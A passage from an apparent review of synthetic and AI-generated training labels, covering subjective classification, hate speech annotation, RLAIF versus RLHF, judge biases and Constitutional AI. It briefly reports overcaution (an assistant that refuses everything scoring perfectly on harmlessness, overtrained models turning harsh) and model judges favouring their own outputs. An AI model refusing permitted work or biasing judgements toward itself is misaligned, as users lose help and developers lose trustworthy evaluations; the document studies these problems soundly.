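In a second analysis, the researchers looked at disagreement within each task, testing the BERT models trained without any real examples on texts with progressively higher agreement between workers. Accuracy rose with agreement on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were sarcasm and financial news, where the models did badly at every level of agreement. Models trained on real data also did better on texts with more agreement, though the effect was usually weaker. The correlations between agreement and accuracy were often above 0.85, partly because each stricter test reused texts from the one before.

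One reason for the pattern is that the "correct" label of a disputed text is usually the one most annotators chose. A different group of annotators might have chosen another label, and a generator has no information about which group the developer hired.

### The irony exception and the use of real examples

Irony in tweets was the only task where synthetic data clearly beat real data, by 9.3 points for both models when the prompt included real examples. Li and colleagues suggest that writing ironic tweets is a creative task with few formal rules, which suits a language model. This cannot be the whole explanation, since sarcastic headlines are also creative writing and synthetic data did 26 points worse than real data there. Quantity does not explain the result either, because the two training sets were the same size.

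This success still depended on people, who had written and labelled the tweets in the prompts. In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether these real tweets are more useful in a prompt or in the training set. They trained BERT on the small set of real tweets used to prompt GPT-3.5, on the synthetic examples, or on both.

| Task | Small real set | Synthetic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in tweets | 67.3 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
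| Emotion in tweets | 64.5 | 64.6 | 70.4 |
| Financial news | 72.5 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 76.1 | 63.6 | 77.5 |
| Humour | 94.8 | 86.9 | 93.3 |

On seven of the ten tasks, the small real set alone did better than the synthetic data made from it. Training on both beat the real set alone on five tasks, and on the other five it made no difference or lowered the score by at most 1.5 points. A developer who has collected real examples of humour should therefore train on them directly. Adding synthetic examples is fairly safe but may not help.

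### What newer generators have changed

Newer models write better prose, but there is little evidence that they have closed the gap on subjective tasks. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Llama 3 70B wrote English examples for sarcasm detection after seeing ten real ones. A small model fine-tuned on those examples scored 12 F1 points higher than Llama 3 did when classifying the texts itself. Fine-tuning on human-labelled data worked better still, by at most 4 points.

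This gap is much smaller than the 26-point gap with GPT-3.5 on sarcastic headlines. However, the dataset was different and the training sets had at most 400 examples. More data hardly helped, whether it came from people or the model, so there may have been too few human examples to show their full value.

*From Measurement Instruments to Data* (2024), a study of classifiers for social concepts, replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3 70B as the generator of synthetic data. The results were almost the same, but slightly better on texts from outside the original source.

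How developers use a generator may matter more than which one they choose. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports that Veselovsky and colleagues found that simple requests for sarcastic text produced unrealistic examples, and proposed basing each example on real text, filtering the results, and working from a list of kinds of sarcasm. It also cites Møller and colleagues, who found that human labels were usually as good as synthetic ones or better on several social-science tasks, but that synthetic examples could help with rare classes.

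### Hate speech aimed at 34 groups

Hate speech detection has both rare classes and disputed labels. In HateXplain, a standard dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most mentioned groups account for 44.4 per cent of the posts labelled with a target, and the ten least mentioned account for 2.7 per cent. Detectors also perform less well on some groups than others. In one benchmark, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 92.8 on posts about Christians and 63.5 on posts about straight people.

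Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fill these gaps with synthetic text in *PersonaHate*. They started with personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary speakers. GPT-4o inferred some from hateful posts on the message board 4chan, and others came from a general collection. An algorithm then selected 2,285 of the roughly 457,000 personas by repeatedly choosing the one least similar to those already chosen.

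Eight language models then used the voice of each persona to write short statements, some favourable and some hostile, about each of 34 groups. Removing refusals left 791,283 statements. Four language models and two moderation tools classified each statement, which counted as hate speech if at least four of the six labelled it that way. About 14 per cent met that threshold. The final training set had 67,452 statements, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for every group.

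Fine-tuning on this set raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from 70.7 to 78.4 per cent on four outside benchmarks, three of them written by people. The score rose by at least 7 points on every benchmark. Nobody wrote or labelled any training examples by hand, though real posts shaped many of the personas.

The gain is measured against the same model without fine-tuning, so it includes whatever the model would have learned from human examples. The researchers did not fine-tune Llama on an equally large human dataset. The closest comparison is Cardiff-RoBERTa, a much smaller detector already trained on 13 hate speech datasets. After further training on PersonaHate, its score rose from 78.5 to 79.0, but its score on one benchmark fell from 90.8 to 84.6, so synthetic data can also weaken what a detector has learned from real posts.

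The evidence on coverage is stronger. Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 statements and changed only its variety. With one generator and five groups, a small model averaged 72.4. Covering all 34 groups raised the average to 74.7, while using all eight generators with five groups raised it to 76.4. Using different generators therefore seems to have helped at least as much as covering more groups.

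The method can also adapt a detector quickly. The researchers generated 540 examples on six newer topics, including hatred related to vaccines, masks and the war in Ukraine. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on a benchmark of such posts rose from 61.0 to 76.7, higher than every commercial model they tested. This is the clearest case for using synthetic text to cover targets that older datasets barely mention.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

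To check the automated labels, the researchers had three people label each of 400 statements. The automated label matched the majority's label on 87 per cent of the statements, and on 276 of the 281 (98 per cent) where all three people agreed.

The automated judges matched people less often on the other 119 statements, which people disputed. An overall match of 87 per cent means 348 statements, which leaves 72 matches among these 119, or about 60 per cent. A coin toss would give 50. The automated judges could therefore replace people on clear cases, but on disputed ones they often sided with the human minority.

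Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are least reliable for implicit hate, quotations, replies that condemn hate, reclaimed slurs and posts whose meaning depends on context. They describe their data as training material, not a replacement for human benchmarks. Their tests also leave out many difficult posts, because they removed those that some benchmarks label as offensive but not hateful. They also removed these posts when choosing how many of the six votes to require.

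Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the posts in HateXplain that such a test omits. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9 per cent of posts with a majority label of "offensive", compared with 50.5 per cent for "hateful" and 35.5 per cent for "normal". In 42.6 per cent of the disputed test posts, all three workers found the post harmful but disagreed on whether it was hateful or offensive.

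Careless reading does not seem to explain this disagreement. Workers also highlighted the words that justified their choice. When two workers gave different labels at this boundary, their highlights overlapped about as much as those of workers who gave the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed.

The researchers trained BERT on these posts in three ways. The first model learned the majority label. The second learned the proportions, so a two-to-one split became 67 and 33 per cent. The third had a separate output for each of 106 workers and averaged those outputs to make a prediction. This approach comes from *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021).

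| Training method | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate output per worker | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot repair the labels, and that labels have to be collected differently, for example by asking people to rate harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, and when workers split two to one on a post, a randomly chosen worker agrees with the majority only 67 per cent of the time. The first model scores 58 per cent on these posts, 9 points lower than that worker. On undisputed posts, where any worker would score 100 per cent, the model is 20 points lower. Much of its drop in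 accuracy on disputed posts therefore comes from the way accuracy is scored.

The same scoring is a poor test of the third method, which is meant to preserve minority opinions. As the researchers point out, averaging the outputs merges those opinions again. The fall in confidence is more useful, because a detector that has low confidence about disputed posts can send them to a person, whereas one that is wrong with 71 per cent confidence is more likely to remove them automatically.

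### When the same words need different labels

One proposed remedy is to have members of the targeted group label the posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this with slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed as signs of solidarity or pride. They took 100 posts for each of three slurs, one aimed at gay people, one at Black people and one at women. Six to nine members of the relevant community labelled each set.

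Agreement was low even within the communities. Across all the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the anti-Black slur and 0.21 for the misogynistic one. In one post, one annotator took the phrase "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé and another took it as nonsense, and they gave the post opposite labels. The annotators were few and came from networks of AI researchers, so their answers do not represent whole communities. But a small, similar group should agree more easily than a large one, which makes the low figures more striking.

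The annotators also judged whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. Their two answers often differed, and in those cases the text alone does not determine the label. Suppose group members write half of the posts with a certain wording, outsiders write the other half, and annotators want only the outsiders' posts reported. A classifier given only the text will be wrong on half of these posts whichever label it assigns, and training it on more examples, real or synthetic, cannot change that.

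Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, Google's moderation tool. For the anti-Black slur, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when annotators assumed an outsider had written it and 0.42 when they assumed a Black author. The tool therefore scores posts as if outsiders wrote them, and a platform that relied on it would tend to suppress Black users' own speech. Giving the classifier the author's identity might reduce the error, but the researchers oppose predicting identity because it would support surveillance.

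### How a majority vote erases a minority

Human labels have a related weakness when developers combine them by majority vote. Suppose a group makes up a share $g$ of the annotators, all its members consider a certain kind of post hateful, and nobody else does. With three randomly chosen annotators per post, the label will be "hateful" with probability

$$3g^2(1-g) + g^3.$$

If only members of one group recognise a post as hateful, and they make up 20 per cent of annotators, a majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators has about a 10 per cent chance of labelling it hateful. With five annotators, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, because a larger sample is less likely to have a majority from such a small group. A classifier trained on these labels will learn that such posts are acceptable. A vote among automated judges can have the same effect, because judges with similar training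 may all miss the same posts.

Real datasets show the same tendency. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined eight tasks in three datasets and found that some annotators agreed with the majority label more often than others, and that agreement could vary significantly between social groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models that learned rules from the labels of individual demographic groups. Most groups had rules that picked out texts the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe.

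The same study suggests adding those rules to the majority's model. The rules can only make a text look less safe, so adding them would help people whose complaints the majority ignores, but not people whose reclaimed language the majority wrongly reports.

Common quality checks can make the problem worse. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that developers who aim for a high alpha have an incentive to remove annotators who disagree. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, so developers need other evidence, such as failed attention checks, before discarding anyone's labels.

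Keeping every annotator's label, or at least the proportions, avoids the loss of information. In the example above, the dataset would record that a fifth of annotators considered the post hateful. A platform would still have to decide, as a matter of policy, whether a fifth is enough to remove it.

### Synthetic annotators with demographic profiles

If a dataset has too few annotators from some groups, a language model could imitate the missing ones. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) gave models a person's profile, with details such as age, race, gender and education, and asked them to rate texts as that person would. The table compares the average error of the best overall model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the error from always guessing the dataset's average rating. The safety scale runs from 1 to 3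 and the others from 1 to 5.

| What people rated | Error of Llama 3.3 70B | Error of always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.488 | 0.829 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 0.927 | 1.045 |
| Politeness of emails | 0.933 | 0.846 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 1.015 | 0.873 |

On politeness and doctors' communication, the imitation was less accurate than predicting one fixed number for everybody. Errors were generally no larger for minority groups than for others. There were a few exceptions, such as people without a high-school diploma, for whom errors on politeness were larger.

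The researchers then added the synthetic ratings to the real ones and trained a model to predict how individual annotators would rate new texts. The synthetic ratings helped for offensiveness and safety, made little difference for politeness and did not help for doctors' communication. For the first two, profiles chosen at random helped more than profiles chosen to represent contrasting views, which suggests that the gain may have come partly from having more ratings rather than from better coverage of particular groups.

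Synthetic ratings helped for offensiveness but not for doctors' communication. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.287 for both, so the amount of disagreement does not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues point instead to the source of the disagreement. In the medical task, people read part of a conversation about prostate cancer, imagined that they were the patient and rated the doctor. Their answers may have depended on their own experiences of illness and doctors, which a list of demographic traits does not contain.

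A profile can also turn into a stereotype. If a model gives every older Black woman the same opinion, it hides the kind of disagreement within a community that the study of reclaimed slurs found. Xu and colleagues recommend using synthetic ratings sparingly on such personal tasks, labelling them clearly, and "never as substitutes for real, diverse human judgments". A developer can first compare the imitated ratings with those of a few real people from each group, and leave out the imitated ratings wherever guessing the average would be more accurate.

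## AI preference labels in place of human ones

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text but not to give answers that people find useful, so developers of AI assistants collect preference labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the assistant more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model's choices instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats these choices as a proxy for people's. The review's key questions are how well the proxy matches human judgement and how the proxy's bias affects the finished assistant.

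### From choices to scores

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A suggests cold water and mild detergent, and answer B suggests bleach, which ruins wool. A label records that A is better, but not by how much. Developers turn many such labels into scores by training a reward model, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

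$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1, this is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

For each label, training penalises the reward model by $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. At a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. If 73 out of 100 labellers choose A, the total penalty is lowest when the gap is about 1.

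The reward model can then score answers that nobody has labelled. In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant $\pi$ writes answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and training adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}).$$

The second term penalizes the assistant for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the assistant could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

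Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. The assistant that maximises the expression above satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. It therefore cancels when this score goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{ref}(A)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{ref}(B)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

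If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the assistant's probability of producing A and halved that of B, the formula gives a 67 per cent probability that A is preferred to B. The developer adjusts the assistant directly until these preference probabilities fit the labels. DPO removes the step of training a separate reward model, but it depends on the labels as much as RLHF does.

### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

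In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of human and AI preference labels. They used existing collections of answer pairs for summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then used each reward model to train an assistant much smaller than PaLM 2 Large, and people compared the assistants' answers.

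| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to no preference training | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to no preference training | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately and judged 88 per cent harmless after training on AI labels, 76 per cent after training on human labels and 64 per cent without either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two did not improve on human labels alone in the set-up they tried.

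Even a weak labeller produced a good assistant. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels 78.0 per cent of the time, and the smallest PaLM 2 model 62.7 per cent. But people preferred the assistant trained on the small model's labels to the untrained one 68 per cent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 per cent for the assistant trained on the large model's labels.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this with a simple model in which annotators judge some pairs carefully and flip a coin on the rest. Suppose 80 per cent of careful judgements favour answer A, but annotators flip a coin 30 per cent of the time. A then gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71 per cent, of the labels. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still comes first. With enough labels, a reward model can therefore recover the right order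 from very noisy choices if the errors are random.

### What the win rates leave out

Lee and colleagues conclude that the large labeller performs well because it agreed with human annotators 78 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 73 to 77 per cent of the time on the same dataset. But they tested the labeller only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. These pairs were presumably easier than average, so the comparison favours the AI labeller.

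The harmlessness score does not measure whether the safer assistant was still useful, because an assistant that refused every request would score 100 per cent. The AI labels also disagreed with the human ones on more than a quarter of the harmlessness pairs. Agreement with human labels is therefore separate from the quality of the finished assistant, and a developer has to measure both.

Answer length also complicates the win rates, because both kinds of preference training produced longer answers, which people may favour for their length alone. After a correction for length, both assistants still beat the untrained one. On a fourth dataset, however, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after this correction, and the researchers left that dataset out of the main comparison. The finding that the labels are equally good therefore applies only to tasks where preference training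 works.

Two assistants can also score 50 per cent against each other when they differ in ways that cancel out. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the assistant trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as an author's age, while the one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. A blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference, but a test that small would detect only large differences.

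### Biases of model judges

Systematic errors in AI labels do not average out the way random errors do. Suppose a short answer deserves a score 0.4 higher than a long one, so that 60 per cent of people prefer it. If a model judge in effect adds 0.5 to the long answer's score, the short one falls 0.1 behind and wins only 48 per cent of the time. Collecting more labels from the same judge would only give a more precise estimate of this reversed preference.

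Position bias is the easiest to correct. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers influenced the labeller's choice, especially in smaller models. They therefore ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If a labeller gives answer A a 60 per cent chance when it comes first and 30 per cent when it comes second, the average is 45 per cent, so the label goes to B. Reversing the order doesn't correct length or style bias, because an answer's length and style are the same in either position.

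Models also tend to favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* measures this by having models score their own and others' summaries from 1 to 5 and comparing the scores. GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own text. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer really is better, so researchers need a separate measure of quality to show bias.

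Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, tested models as judges on questions with known answers. Stronger models were better judges overall, but they overestimated their own accuracy, and their judgements suffered more when their own answers were wrong. Altering the text to disguise its author made judges more accurate, though some alterations did not help. This suggests that part of the self-preference bias comes from recognisable style.

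Self-preference is a particular risk when a model labels data for its own training, because each round can reinforce its existing habits, but the model can still improve. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a small model scored its own answers from 1 to 10, and training used those scores directly instead of a reward model. People preferred the trained model to the original 66 per cent of the time on helpful dialogue. This was a single training run from a weak starting point, where judging an answer may have been much easier than writing a good one.

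### What accuracy means when people disagree

A labeller that agrees with people 75 per cent of the time may be nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on how often people agree with each other. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular of two answers. Two people chosen at random agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

The best possible labeller always picks the more popular answer, and it agrees with a random person with probability $q$. If people agree 70 per cent of the time on every pair, $q$ is 82 per cent. But they would also agree 70 per cent of the time overall if they were unanimous on 40 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then the best labeller would match a random person only 70 per cent of the time. In general, if average agreement between people is $a$, the best achievable figure lies between $a$ and

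$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, measured agreement between people on two kinds of judgement. The table applies the formula to these figures and to the one for summaries.

| Judgement | Agreement between two people | Best achievable agreement with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 70% | 70–82% |
| Quality of summaries | 73–77% | 73–87% |
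| Harmlessness | 86% | 86–92% |

GPT-4 agreed with people 75.4 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 78.0 per cent on harmlessness. The helpfulness figure is within the achievable range and the harmlessness figure is well below it, although counting every disagreement as an error would make GPT-4 seem slightly better at harmlessness. The comparison is clearer for pairs on which three people all agreed, where GPT-4 rarely contradicted them about harmlessness (97.6 per cent agreement) but did so more often about helpfulness (84.7 per cent).

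Even these figures may overstate how closely GPT-4 agrees with human annotators. Before choosing, the annotators read lists of important features of a good answer, written by GPT-4 and another model. These lists may have brought the annotators' judgements closer to the models'.

Zhou and colleagues then used GPT-4's scores instead of human labels as the benchmark's correct answers, so "accuracy" means agreement with GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 83.8 per cent on pairs of answers about helpfulness, higher than GPT-4's agreement with people. Models may share preferences that people do not, and using a model's scores as the correct answers raises the measured accuracy of other models with the same preferences.

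A judge's accuracy also depends on how many answers it has to compare. When Claude had to rank the best answer in a list above every weaker one, its score fell to 70.5 per cent for helpfulness and from 76.4 to 51.8 per cent for harmlessness. Training and deployment often involve choosing the best of many answers, so accuracy on pairs can overstate how well a judge will perform.

### Sending the doubtful labels to people

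Since AI labels are cheap and mostly right, a developer could have people label only the pairs the AI is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds those pairs with a reward model. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train the reward model on its labels. For each pair, they then subtract the model's score for the answer GPT-4o rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o chose. A small or negative difference means that the label does not fit the pattern of the other labels and is more likely to be wrong.

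The researchers automatically reverse the labels with the most negative gaps and send the next most doubtful ones to people. They then train a new reward model on the AI labels that seem reliable and the human labels, repeating the human labels several times so that the AI labels don't outweigh them. Then they look for doubtful labels again. They run this process on a quarter of the data and use the final reward model to label the whole collection.

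On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7 per cent accurate. After people labelled 6 per cent of the collection, the reward model reached 89.6 per cent accuracy on separate test pairs. On the Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent after people labelled 7 per cent of the pairs. All of the human labelling fell within one quarter of the data, where people labelled roughly one pair in four. Each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on the dialogues, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

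Both the human labels and the way of using them were necessary. In a test on the dialogues, the score started at 75.0 per cent. Five rounds without human labels raised it to 75.7 per cent, and five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels, raised it to 75.8 per cent. The full method raised it to 87.7 per cent.

The final accuracies are surprisingly high. The reward model that labelled the summaries scored 88.0 per cent, but if people agree on at most 77 per cent of summary pairs, even a perfect labeller should match a single person no more than 87 per cent of the time. The test labels were probably more consistent than those of ordinary annotators, so a developer with noisier labels should expect lower accuracy.

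Xu and colleagues also trained assistants with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often a judge preferred these assistants' answers to those of a model without preference training.

| Labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

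The mixed labels did better than human labels alone, which the researchers attribute to the removal of noisy examples. But the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a reward model that smooths out human inconsistency may also bring the labels closer to what another language model favours. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human evaluators.

The method looks for labels that do not fit the overall pattern, so it can miss a bias that is consistent across the labels. If GPT-4o consistently favours long answers, the reward model will learn to favour them too. A long answer that wrongly won will then show a large gap, so the label will not be sent to a person for review. The automatic reversals could even flip correct labels that favour short answers.

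*Hybrid Preferences* (2024), by Miranda and colleagues, offers another way to choose which pairs people should label. The researchers collected 10,000 pairs with both human and AI labels. They then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on a given split between human and AI labels, and chose the split with the best predicted performance. The resulting mixture worked better than either kind of label alone. Prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns gained most from human labels. One plausible reason is that AI labellers already handle simple or plainly dangerous requests well, while very complex ones can be too hard for paid annotators too. Unlike searching for labels that do not fit, this approach can detect consistent biases, as long as the performance measure does not share them.

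### Consistency and whose judgement it reflects

Human labels are an imperfect standard. Liu and colleagues cite reports that more than 20 per cent of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy, and they give tiredness and lack of expertise as causes. Companies often have experts check annotators' work, but an expert and a careful annotator may prefer different answers. Liu and colleagues therefore propose testing whether each annotator's own labels are consistent. Apart from cost, the best argument for AI labels is that a language model does not get tired.

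*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers that seem to support this argument. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favoured. For pairs where at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, they counted how often a labeller chose the answer with no support. Where principles conflicted, they worked out which ones each labeller put first and compared the resulting rankings with people's. The table gives the results for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

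| Labeller | Went against agreed principles | Pairs of principles ranked in the opposite order to people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | – |
| Reward model trained on human labels (Llama 3) | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 35.1% |

The first column exaggerates the models' advantage. GPT-4o's judgements determined which answers the principles favoured, so its own figure mostly measures its agreement with itself, as Buyl and colleagues point out. The count also excluded pairs where a language model declined to choose, whereas the human labels include choices between almost equally good answers. Some of the 28.9 per cent may be GPT-4o's mistakes rather than people's.

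The second column matters more to a developer who wants to replace human labellers. Two unrelated rankings would put half of all pairs in opposite orders, and DeepSeek-V3's ranking was no closer than that to the human one on this dataset. On a second dataset it was much closer, with 16.1 per cent of pairs in opposite orders. People most often put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty first, while the three language models mostly favoured supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. Each ranking is defensible, but a developer who switches from human to AI labels changes the assistant's priorities without deciding to. Buyl and colleagues liken the present process to a "kangaroo court", because nobody records or reviews these choices.

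Agreement among human labellers can also mislead. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers classifying television programmes by violence got their labellers to agree, but with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have agreed. Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on judgements that represent those users. Using human labels doesn't guarantee this, because hired annotators may not represent those users either.

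### How developers divide the work

AI feedback now does more than fill in for annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes developers using it both to replace human preference data and to add to it. They also use model judges to evaluate finished models and to score answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checkable answer. They also move some of the human work from choosing between answers to deciding what the criteria should be. (A related method has the AI choose according to a short written list of general principles.)

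In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people more often when it used explicit criteria. When it scored answers directly, it matched unanimous human choices 76.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 85.6 per cent on harmlessness. When it first listed up to five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, those figures rose to 84.7 and 97.6 per cent. Because GPT-4 wrote the criteria itself, they could not correct a mistaken idea of what people want.

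For large collections, the 2026 review describes new work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and, under certain conditions, is mathematically guaranteed to recover human preferences. The idea resembles the correction for estimating an average from machine labels, which needs a random sample of human checks. The human labels in Xu and colleagues' method are targeted rather than random, so they can improve a reward model but cannot show how often the remaining AI labels are wrong or whether those labels are biased towards long answers.

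A developer can afford to check AI labels with both targeted and random human labels. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 100,000 human-labelled preference pairs would cost $130,000, and the same number of synthetic ones would cost between about $1,000 and $2,000. Adding 6,000 targeted human labels and 1,000 random ones would cost another $9,100. The developer could use the random sample to measure how often the AI labeller agrees with people, to within about 3 percentage points. If the disagreements were concentrated in pairs where the AI had chosen the longer answer, the developer would know to collect more human labels for pairs of that kind.

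## Synthetic data for safety training

Safety training teaches an assistant which requests to refuse and, now that assistants also send emails and run programs, which actions not to take on its own. Synthetic data is hard to use here because the labels express values and a faulty model may pass its faults on to models trained on its output. Developers have still used machine-generated safety labels since at least 2022.

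### Labels from written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harmlessness. They started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, even with harmful requests. In the first stage, this model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, criticised each answer according to a written principle, and then rewrote it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and wrote a new one that advised against the idea. The model revised each answer four times, using principles drawn at random from a list of 16, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the results.

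In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one, again following a randomly chosen principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that learned from both human and AI labels.

| Part of the preference training | From people | From models |
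|---|---|---|
| Prompts designed to draw out harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Choices of the less harmful answer | 0 | 182,831 |
| Choices of the more helpful answer | 135,296 | 0 |
| Principles | 16 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues replaced all the human labels for harmlessness with AI-generated ones but kept human labels for helpfulness. Human judgement about harm still shaped the AI labels through the written principles, each of which guided about 11,000 labels on average. The researchers had chosen these principles informally and thought that a wider group of people should write future versions.

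Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of assistants and chose the better answer at each step. They found the assistant trained on AI labels significantly less harmful than the ones trained on human labels, and not much less helpful. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers told these crowdworkers that, of two equally harmless answers, they should prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that avoided the subject. The people who supplied the earlier human labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion, so the assistants trained on their labels had learned a different standard from the one used in the test.

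The main practical advantage of written principles is that a developer can change the standard without paying for new labels. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing the better of two answers, it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100 per cent, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99 per cent requires a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, between the scores of the two answers, while a label of 60 per cent requires a gap of only 0.41.

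### Whose answers make the best training pairs

Bai and colleagues had their model choose between its own answers. A developer could instead take the preferred answers from a stronger model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this works badly for safety, even though a stronger model seems likely to provide better examples.

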